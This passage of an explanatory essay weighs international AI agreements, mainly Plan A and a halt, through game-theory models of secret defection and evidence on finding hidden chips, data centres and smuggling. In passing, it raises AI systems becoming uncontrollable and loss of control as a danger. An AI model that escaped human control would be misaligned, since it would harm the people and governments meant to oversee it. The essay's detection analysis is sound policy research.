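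Plan A's supporters also assume that the parties will cheat if they can. Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that a government should find it worth signing even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as possible. His claim that cheating would be impossible goes too far, since the plan allows for 1.5% of existing chips remaining hidden. The group argues that a covert project with so few chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, and that the two governments should have finished with the agreement by then. *Additional research for Plan A* is more cautious, describing its modelling of covert projects as a best guess on a question that divided the team.

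The hidden chips are one reason Alexander thinks a deal should not go too slowly. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, nobody will be able to verify much. Most of all, he worries that the deal will fall apart. If the parties wait fifty years and then quarrel, they will be in the same position as when they began.

Some readers called the chip registry Orwellian, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that charge. The objection is stronger against MIRI's draft, because inspectors would follow the careers of individual researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

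### What a hidden chip is worth

If a government had hidden 100,000 advanced chips, a halt might leave it the only one still training better models. Everything its project learned would add to its lead, and it could take its time. Under Plan A, the same project would have to compete with many millions of declared chips running ever better models.

The gap would also widen if the declared stock kept growing. Suppose 1.5% of the world's chips were hidden at the start and the declared stock then doubled every year. After five years, a covert project that got no new chips would have only about 0.05% of the total. If the declared stock stayed the same size, as it might under a strict halt, the project would keep its 1.5% share, except for any chips that wore out.

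This is why Plan A would let computing power grow while holding back algorithms. A new data centre helps only its owner, but a covert project can use a new training method as soon as it leaks. Plan A would also make companies publish their ideas so that neither country could gain a secret lead, which would give covert projects access to new methods even without a leak. Regulators would therefore steer companies toward progress that comes from more chips, or from improvements that are hard to copy, such as methods that work only at a very large scale.

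The scenario includes a long halt, called Plan S, which the AI Futures Project told a critic in an online discussion might even be better than Plan A. One version of Plan S would dismantle the entire supply chain for AI chips. The group worries that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would confer little strategic advantage under Plan A, might confer a real one in a world that had stopped making them.

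A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce the scenario, preferred a different compromise. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but not algorithms, expecting research to slow because researchers would have so few chips for experiments. He thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Governments would not have to police ideas, which is the hardest part of MIRI's draft. But a covert project would benefit from every published improvement, and its hidden chips would give it a bigger advantage because chips were scarce.

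Plan A has the opposite problem. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if governments suppress algorithms while data centres multiply, an eventual breakthrough will have a far larger effect because so many chips will be available to use it. The owner of a covert project would ignore the ceiling even if the owners of whitesites obeyed it.

Keeping AI advances secret would not necessarily prevent governments from using them covertly. One critic of Plan A wanted governments to forbid the publication of AI advances and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Someone asked him what would happen if a laboratory discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. Both governments would know the method, and each could use it in secret. He had no real solution and said his main aim was to buy time. MIRI's draft has the same problem. Researchers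 who accidentally discovered a forbidden method would report it to the Technical Body, which must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, the two governments best able to run a covert project.

The comparison so far favours growth, but it leaves out what happens if a government openly breaks the agreement. It could expel the inspectors and take over the chips in its declared data centres. By MIRI's figures, a single data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in under three hours. Under Plan A there would be far more of these data centres, and they would already be running models as capable as the best human researchers. The government could use those models to develop their successors, so the breakout time might be very short.

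Dismantling the supply chain would protect best against an open breach. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. They rejected this option in their own draft because existing AI is useful and they believe inspectors could keep track of the chips. Their halt therefore has some of both weaknesses, because a hidden project would be valuable and the declared chips would still be there for a government to seize.

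Someone who mainly fears secret cheating should therefore lean toward Plan A, and someone who mainly fears an open collapse should prefer fewer chips. But what the parties achieve before the agreement ends also matters. Plan A assumes that AI systems just short of superintelligence would be safe enough to help work out how to control it. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because such systems might themselves be uncontrollable, or might not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo himself sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt his own plan, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

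## The case that secret defection pays

The designers of both agreements expect governments to cheat if they can, and they try to make cheating slow and dangerous. Sceptics doubt that anyone can make it slow or dangerous enough. They argue that the first state to build a sufficiently powerful AI could gain so much that governments would still be tempted to try in secret, despite a treaty or the threat of sabotage. A government that believes this has little reason to hold back and would do better to keep its lead, so that a rival who cheats catches up but doesn't overtake it.

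### Keeping a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes such a policy for the United States. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and the paper presents two scenarios for that year. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

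Chips account for most of the gap between American and Chinese AI developers. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers have still stayed close behind by smuggling chips, renting them in data centres abroad, and training models on answers collected from American models through thousands of fake accounts (distillation). It wants the United States to stop all of this and to tighten its limits on chipmaking machinery. The American rules of November on chips rented abroad do part of what it wants.

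Anthropic mainly worries that the Chinese government would use the best AI for repression and military superiority. It also argues that companies in a close race skip safety measures, so a wide lead would leave time for caution. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go better if the United States were well ahead. Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors ran short of chips, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't refute them.

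The argument that cheating pays depends on something close to a finish line, a point after which one country has won for good. Its supporters usually have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to take control of everyone else. They expect it to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match humans at most or all mental work. The paper rejects the idea of a finish line, and it doesn't claim that agreements are bound to fail.

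*Against racing to AGI* sets out the argument, although its authors, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reject it. Each of two countries scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, since it scores 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty in which both promise to hold back doesn't change the scores unless cheaters expect to be penalised.

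A lead protects a country in this position against a rival's secret work. Suppose the leader needs two more years to reach a capability that others can't counter, and its rival is 18 months behind. If both keep working at the same speed, the leader gets there first and the rival gains no monopoly by working in secret. If the leader pauses for 18 months while the rival secretly continues, the rival catches up.

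### When cheating pays

The temptation to cheat depends on the potential gain and the risk of getting caught. Game theorists model this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides how hard to look for violations. The simple version below holds the chance of detection fixed and covers only the first player's decision.

Let G be what a state gains if its covert project succeeds undetected, L what it loses if others catch it, C the cost of hiding the project, and p the chance that others catch it in time to stop it. Obeying the rules counts as zero. A cheater collects G with probability 1 − p, loses L with probability p, and pays C either way. On average, cheating pays when

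(1 − p)G − pL − C > 0

which is the same as

p < (G − C) / (G + L)

To deter the state, the regime has to raise p to at least the fraction on the right. The table gives this threshold for three sizes of prize when the penalty is 20 and hiding costs nothing. The numbers are illustrative, and only their proportions matter.

| Gain from success (G) | Chance of detection needed | Chance needed each year if the project takes three years |
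|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 13% |
| 100 | 83% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 73% |

A regime that catches slightly more than one cheater in three is enough to deter cheating if the prize is 10, but if the prize is 1,000, cheating is still worthwhile under one that catches 97 in 100.

The last column assumes that inspectors have the same chance of finding the project each year. If that chance is 45%, a project escapes detection for three years about 17% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55), so inspectors catch it 83% of the time. To catch a project that needs only one year equally often, they would need an 83% chance of finding it in that year. Intelligence recursion would therefore make deterrence harder by both increasing the prize and shortening the time inspectors have to find the project. The chance of stopping a project also falls if other governments discover it but hesitate to act.

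Heavier penalties would help, but they would have to be very large. If the prize is worth 100 and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must also be 100 to offset the expected gain from defecting. If the chance of detection is only 20%, the penalty must be 400. When the prize is world domination, only something like a major war would be a large enough penalty, and a threat to start one is hard to believe.

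This is a particular problem for MAIM because its main penalty is the loss of the project. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, discusses a similar problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that a leading state could deter attacks on its AI projects by threatening only to damage the attacker's AI in return. He writes that a state that is losing the race might gladly trade its rook for the leader's queen, and cites a commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr.

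A cheater can reason similarly. A state that obeys the rules has no forbidden project either, so a cheater whose project is wrecked ends up only a little worse off than if it had never started. Suppose nothing else happens to the cheater, so L is zero, and C, which includes the cost of building the project, is 5. With a prize of 100, the required chance of detection is 95%. Sabotage that also destroyed the cheater's lawful data centres would deter it better, but would be more likely to start a war.

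Rewards for compliance can partly replace penalties. If a state values the benefits of belonging to Plan A at 80 and would forfeit them if caught, it has 100 to lose instead of 20, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 83% to 50%. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such rewards must come out of what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, since a state that gave more than this would be better off without the agreement.

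Making projects more expensive to hide also lowers the chance of detection needed to deter them. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 20, raising the cost of hiding from 0 to 40 lowers the required chance to 50%. Controls on chip sales can raise that cost even if they never expose anyone.

### Why later punishment may come too late

Most agreements between states don't need detection rates anywhere near 83%, because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose a trade agreement is worth 5 a year to each country over ten years. A country that broke it would make 20 in the first year, but the other would then cancel the agreement, and the cheater would lose the 50 it would have earned by complying. Each country therefore has good reason to comply even though nobody can force it to.

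The folk theorem in game theory generalizes this result. If players care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end, the threat of losing future cooperation can keep them from cheating. The threat can fail if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both players cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

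A successful covert AI project might give its owner such a decisive advantage that the other parties could not punish it later. They could cancel the agreement, but the owner would no longer need it.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how far this undermines cooperation. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. The winner receives A and the other a smaller amount, B. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the danger of catastrophe.

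When its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing, and a cautious country would have a 20% chance against an accelerating one. The left side is then 0.3 × 100, or 30. If the shared danger is below 30, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 30, neither wants to be the first to accelerate, and mutual restraint can last. But mutual racing can last too, so the countries still have to find a way to settle on restraint.

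Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, with both earning returns from ordinary AI progress until then. Restraint can survive under a "grim trigger", a rule by which any acceleration leads both countries to accelerate for good. This works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if mutual restraint brings better returns before AGI than mutual racing.

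Repeated play helps while AGI is distant. If the chance of its arrival is 5% a round, the countries can expect to collect the ordinary returns 19 times before it comes, so losing the better returns is a serious punishment. If the chance is 50%, they can expect to collect them only once. An agreement signed early might hold for years and then weaken as the technology approached the capability it was meant to prevent. The punishment also works only if each country notices that the other has accelerated, and a covert project is designed to go unnoticed.

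Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game that the United States and China play only once. Both countries end up choosing sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough.

### Fear of a rival's project

A state may also cheat because it suspects that its rival already does. Suppose a government has little ambition to dominate anyone and would gain only 10 from a successful covert project. If the penalty for being caught is 20, a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Now suppose it also believes there is a 30% chance that its rival has a covert project that will succeed, and that it would lose 200 if the rival dominated it. If its own project could prevent this, success would be worth another 60, making 70 in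 all, and deterring it would require a 78% chance of detection.

This government wants only to protect itself, but its rival cannot know that. An intelligence service that found the project would see undeclared chips and secret research, just as it would if the government were trying to dominate. The rival might then start its own covert project, also to protect itself, and both governments would have broken a halt they preferred to keep.

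Fear that a rival will accelerate also weakens the deterrent effect of shared danger. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, both countries suffer the loss c as soon as one accelerates. A country that expects its rival to accelerate therefore expects to suffer that loss whatever it does, and accelerating too would improve its chance of winning, however large c is. This result depends on their assumption that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If a second project added to the danger, a government that feared the danger enough might still hold back.

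*Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible. It adds that a country's behaviour affects what its opponent does. This is a good argument against racing openly, since an opponent can see restraint and respond to it. It is weaker against secret work, because the opponent can't be sure that visible restraint is real.

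Keeping a lead reduces the leader's fear but increases its rival's. If American models were two years ahead and the gap was growing, Chinese leaders would have more reason to hide a project or attack an American one. Mueller compares the position they could face to Japan's in 1941, when strategic desperation drove the country into a disastrous war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries about what would happen if either country thought the other was about to achieve superintelligence. He recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

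Anthropic expects a large lead to act as a deterrent and give the United States leverage in negotiations. The lead may do so if China believes it can be safe as the weaker party. Otherwise, a wider lead could make China more willing to take risks, a possibility Anthropic gives little attention in its paper.

### How large the prize is

The numbers so far are based on an assumed value for winning the race. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would let a country dominate the losers completely. If it wouldn't, the losers could still resist and might eventually catch up.

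Nuclear weapons are one reason for doubt. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could test either operation realistically in advance. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade such a rival. It could still gain a great deal by other means, but the rival would keep its independence.

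In the same collection, Coe's co-author Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones so close together that the first power to get there will not be able to reshape the world. They also expect leaders to be unsure how large their advantage is and how long it will last, which should discourage dramatic moves. A July 2026 RAND report adds that the losers of a sprint to advanced AI could later pull ahead if they were somewhat better at managing its risks and recovering from accidents.

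A secret lead in AI might last longer than a commercial one. Anthropic's account of distillation suggests that leads are hard to preserve, since Chinese companies have stayed close behind American ones partly by training on their models' answers. But a covert project need not offer its model to customers, so rivals could not copy it this way. They would have to steal the model itself or the ideas behind it.

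These doubts reduce the temptation only if they are strong. Suppose a government thinks a successful covert project has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of bringing lasting domination, worth 1,000. The average gain is 109, and if the penalty for being caught is 20, the chance of detection must be about 84% to deter the project. If the government puts the chance of domination at 1%, the average gain falls to about 20 and the required chance of detection to about 50%. A small chance of an enormous prize can make cheating attractive, at least to leaders who weigh the averages. Leaders who dislike large gambles would be easier to deter.

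The temptation to defect secretly depends on the prize that leaders expect, which may differ greatly from the real one. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's power to change the military balance while its rival feels insecure. He recognizes that governments have limited control over such claims, since AI companies have strong reasons to promise investors a great deal. A Chinese official who believed what Anthropic writes about the value of a two-year lead would have to conclude that the prize is large.

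States could also reduce the advantage of getting AGI first by becoming able to withstand whatever its first owner did. They would then have less to fear from coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, drawing on measures that helped keep the Cold War stable.

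The rules of an agreement also affect the prize. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. For the same reason, a covert AI project would gain more under a halt than under Plan A. If the prize were 1,000 under a halt and 100 under Plan A, the required chance of detection would be 98% under a halt and 83% under Plan A. Plan A would be easier to enforce in this respect, though an 83% chance of detection would still be hard to achieve.

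### When success is dangerous too

A covert project might also build a powerful AI and then lose control of it. Suppose this happens to 20% of successful projects, and that the state loses 300 when it does and gains the usual 100 when it doesn't. The average value of a successful project is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. With the usual penalty of 20, the chance of detection needed to deter the project falls from 83% to 50%. If the chance of losing control is 25%, the average value is zero, and inspections would not be needed to deter a state that believed this.

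*Against racing to AGI* names several other dangers that could reduce the value of winning. A small group could take over an obedient AGI and misuse it. Rivals could start a preventive war. Rapid change could break down social institutions one after another, or people could gradually hand so much power to AI systems that they lose control without any single disaster. The paper stresses that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the rest. If five independent dangers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

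A government can believe that AI development is dangerous and continue anyway. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that someone facing this much uncertainty would wait. Tan models the race as a preemption game, in which waiting may let someone else move first, and includes losses from failure beyond the money invested.

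Estimates of the danger also vary widely. A government that put the chance of losing control at 5% would value the same project at 80 and be deterred only if the chance of detection reached 80%. If several governments could each start a covert project, the one that worried least would be the most likely to try. Its estimate might also be the least reliable, since it would have to judge the safety of its AI without outside advice or criticism.

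The danger therefore helps deterrence most when governments agree about it and can see that the others agree. Abraham and colleagues similarly think that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks and a way to verify what each country is doing. A private warning to one government may not achieve much if that government doubts that its rival is equally worried.

### The price of being watched

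Even a very large reward for cheating would not threaten an agreement if inspectors could catch every cheater in time. Coe and Vaynman therefore think the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors go anywhere, at any moment. They show that if this had no other consequences, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a country whose rival cheated would know at once and could respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so neither country would be worse off for having signed.

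Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to a military base may show them that it contains no banned weapons, but also how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word. The inspecting state may sincerely promise not to exploit what it learns, but the inspected state has no reason to rely on that promise.

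Suppose it takes an 83% chance of detection to deter a state from cheating, and the most access the state can safely allow gives inspectors a 60% chance of catching it. No agreement is then possible, even if both governments are honest and would be better off with one. If the state could safely allow enough access for a 90% chance, the two governments could agree on any level of access that gives inspectors between an 83% and a 90% chance. Better inspection technology helps if it raises the chance of detection without exposing more secrets.

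Coe and Vaynman found evidence of the trade-off in three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because its government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003.

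Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for broad limits on armaments because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this history to AI, beginning with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the inspectors who might settle the matter could also spy. The two countries had other disagreements too, but the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed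 inspectors.

AI looks like a hard case for arms control. Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see sensitive secrets. States could accept inspections of nuclear power stations because the inspections reveal little about their other military forces. A data centre may use the same chips for commercial, scientific, intelligence and military work, so inspectors might need access to algorithms, training data and details of how the models are used.

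In Daley's account, even records of chip use might show inspectors how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for military work. Inspectors could also learn how a leading company organises its training, which its competitors would pay a great deal to know.

Better analysis may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technologies such as small satellites and AI can improve the monitoring of an agreement but also make espionage more effective. The inspected state also can't take back the records it shares, and records that seem harmless today might reveal a company's research schedule to a more capable AI system in a few years.

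Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts access, so its rival is less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which would require even more access than the state has already refused. He suggests designing monitoring to reveal only facts relevant to compliance, and letting the inspected state check what information has left the building. He acknowledges that whether this can work against a determined government is still conjecture.

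Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable rather than try to control AI itself. It could, for instance, require separate hardware or technical markers. This could make limits on AI weapons easier to check, but it would do much less about a covert project to build superintelligence, which could look entirely civilian until its owner decided how to use the result.

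Coe and Vaynman's optimism about a world without the trade-off also needs qualifying for AI. They assume that enough access would make cheating visible, which is plausible for warships and large data centres but much less so for a small team's research on training methods. Their model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, which could lead a government to punish a rival that had obeyed every rule. Even a state willing to expose all its secrets might therefore be unable to fully reassure its rivals about its research.

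The trade-off also affects the two sides differently. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would announce their largest training runs and let each other monitor them. The agreement could suit both countries if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead would bring a lasting advantage, the country behind might welcome the warning, but the leader would have little reason to give it. The policy Anthropic recommends would thus increase American influence over the terms of an agreement while giving Washington less reason to accept one that applied equally to both.

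## Finding a hidden computing project

Under the earlier assumptions about prize and penalty, deterring a covert project may require an 83% chance of catching it in time. Rivals' chance of doing so depends mostly on the project's size. A hidden data centre with 100,000 chips is a large industrial site, while 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Investigators can look for the buildings that house the chips or try to account for the chips themselves.

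### Buildings, power and people

A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. Satellites can photograph the cleared ground, the halls going up and the transformers on site, and analysts can compare images to track the pace of work. Permits and company announcements are less dependable. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, treats satellite images as an independent check on both and as one of several tools for monitoring future agreements.

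Once the building is finished, the cooling equipment is the best clue, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) works out how conspicuous this equipment would be at different sizes if nobody tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of finding it from outside |
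|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | High |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Low |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Close to none |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has no cooling towers, so it lacks the main feature that would distinguish it from neighbouring buildings.

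The threshold of 10,000 is based on one test. Software written by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence and that intelligence agencies may do better. Searching a whole country also produces false leads. If such software scanned 100,000 buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to check 1,000 buildings that aren't data centres.

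Aircraft can take sharper pictures and photograph a building from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them, and the pictures still show only the outside of the building.

Investigators could also search electricity records, because a data centre running a training job draws nearly the same power around the clock, while offices and shops use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and American officials have counted 137 of these mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to check. But a site drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators also need the utility's records, and a government hiding a project could refuse to provide them, falsify them or generate its own power.

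Epoch AI, a research group that maps American data centres from public sources, says it will never hear about some of the more obscure ones. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Even when it understands a building perfectly, it may not know who is using the chips inside.

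Someone who works on a hidden computing project could reveal it and report what its chips are computing, which photographs can't show. As an invented example, if 500 people know what a site is for, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, there is a 39% chance that at least one does so in the first year and a 92% chance over five years. With 50 people, the chances are 5% and 22%. However, a government that isolates its staff and threatens their families lowers everyone's chance of talking at once, and most of the builders and electricians may never learn what the building is for.

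### Accounting for the chips

The other approach is to follow chips from the factory. Very few companies make them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect inspectors to be able to track new chips, and in the worst case governments could stop production altogether. Finding the chips already in use is harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 3 million of them (15%), though it was looking only for large sites. It can name the companies that own 15.7 million (78%). Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace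 many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips (5%) unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The total is given in chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

The upper limit is less certain than it looks, because the company recorded as a chip's owner may have sold it or moved it abroad. Public sources have tied few chips to particular buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogued more than 500 large systems from public data and estimated that these were only 10–20% of those in existence. Governments can demand sales records and declarations that researchers never see, so they should be able to locate considerably more.

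But a government would still have to find the missing chips by subtracting the ones it can account for from its estimate of the total. If that estimate is off by 5%, the error is a million chips, as large as the gap the government is trying to explain. China's total is especially uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries two methods. One adds up the chips China has obtained by every route, and the other estimates the total from what China's AI models need for training and use. If the two disagreed by several hundred thousand chips, an American analyst couldn't tell whether the difference came from a covert project or a mistake.

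Chips could also report their location. A trusted server would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This would reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone to Beijing, but not which building it was in. Someone who extracted the key could fake the location, and most older chips lack the feature. If an owner disconnected a chip, it would stop replying, and inspectors would at least know that it was missing.

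### What smuggling has shown

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the number smuggled in gives some indication of how well anyone can keep track of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing power.

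Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

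The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is less reassuring because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's second method draws on the same work.

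Two of the documented cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in all of them. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. The front company was buying far more servers than it could house. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its report in April.

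Investigators could spot mismatches by comparing purchases with floor space, electricity contracts and customs records. In an example from September, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Such statistics are published months after the shipments, and they show only that chips have probably been diverted, not where they went.

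Arrests can also come too late. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS. An investigation that exposes one repeat smuggler may uncover years of earlier shipments, but by then the buyers have the chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by IAPS, an American think tank on AI policy, describes it as nearly impossible to verify who uses the chips once they are inside China.

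Epoch AI estimates that investigators have noticed between 10% and 80% of chip smuggling, most likely 25%. The estimate is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is far below 83%, though smuggling is only a loose guide to a treaty violation. American investigators had no right to search Chinese data centres, and an agreement might give them one. But smugglers had to find customers, and journalists could phone their shops, while a government diverting chips to itself would not have to advertise.

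The smuggled chips also went to many different buyers. To train one large model on them, the Chinese government would have had to gather them in one place or link the sites that held them, and either step would have left further traces.

### How many chips Plan A would miss

The AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power a government could hide under Plan A, its proposal for managed growth. It imagined a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the agreement, and a competent American effort to stop it. It gave an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so China's hidden share would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

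Several other figures are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse because they refer to different dates and totals.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% located | Start of Plan A, around 2029 | Share of the world's existing AI chips |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents hidden | Start of Plan A | Median estimate of what China could divert, about 0.75% of 200 million |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents hidden | Start of Plan A | Covert project in one branch of the scenario, about 0.25% of 200 million |
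| About 1 million chips unaccounted for | Paper of July 2026 | About 5% of 20.2 million |
| 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled | End of 2025 | About 3% of the world's computing power |

The 98.5% figure leaves 1.5% hidden. That is close to the top of the AI Futures Project's range, so the figure seems to describe a bad case for the inspectors, while 1.5 million is the middle estimate. A member of the group said that the 1.5 million does not yet account for the chance of detection. A reader found this hard to reconcile with a range that already assumes no unambiguous evidence. The most likely explanation is that the range covers taking the chips, and that the United States would have more chances to find them once they were in use. The 500,000 is an assumption that the scenario's plot required.

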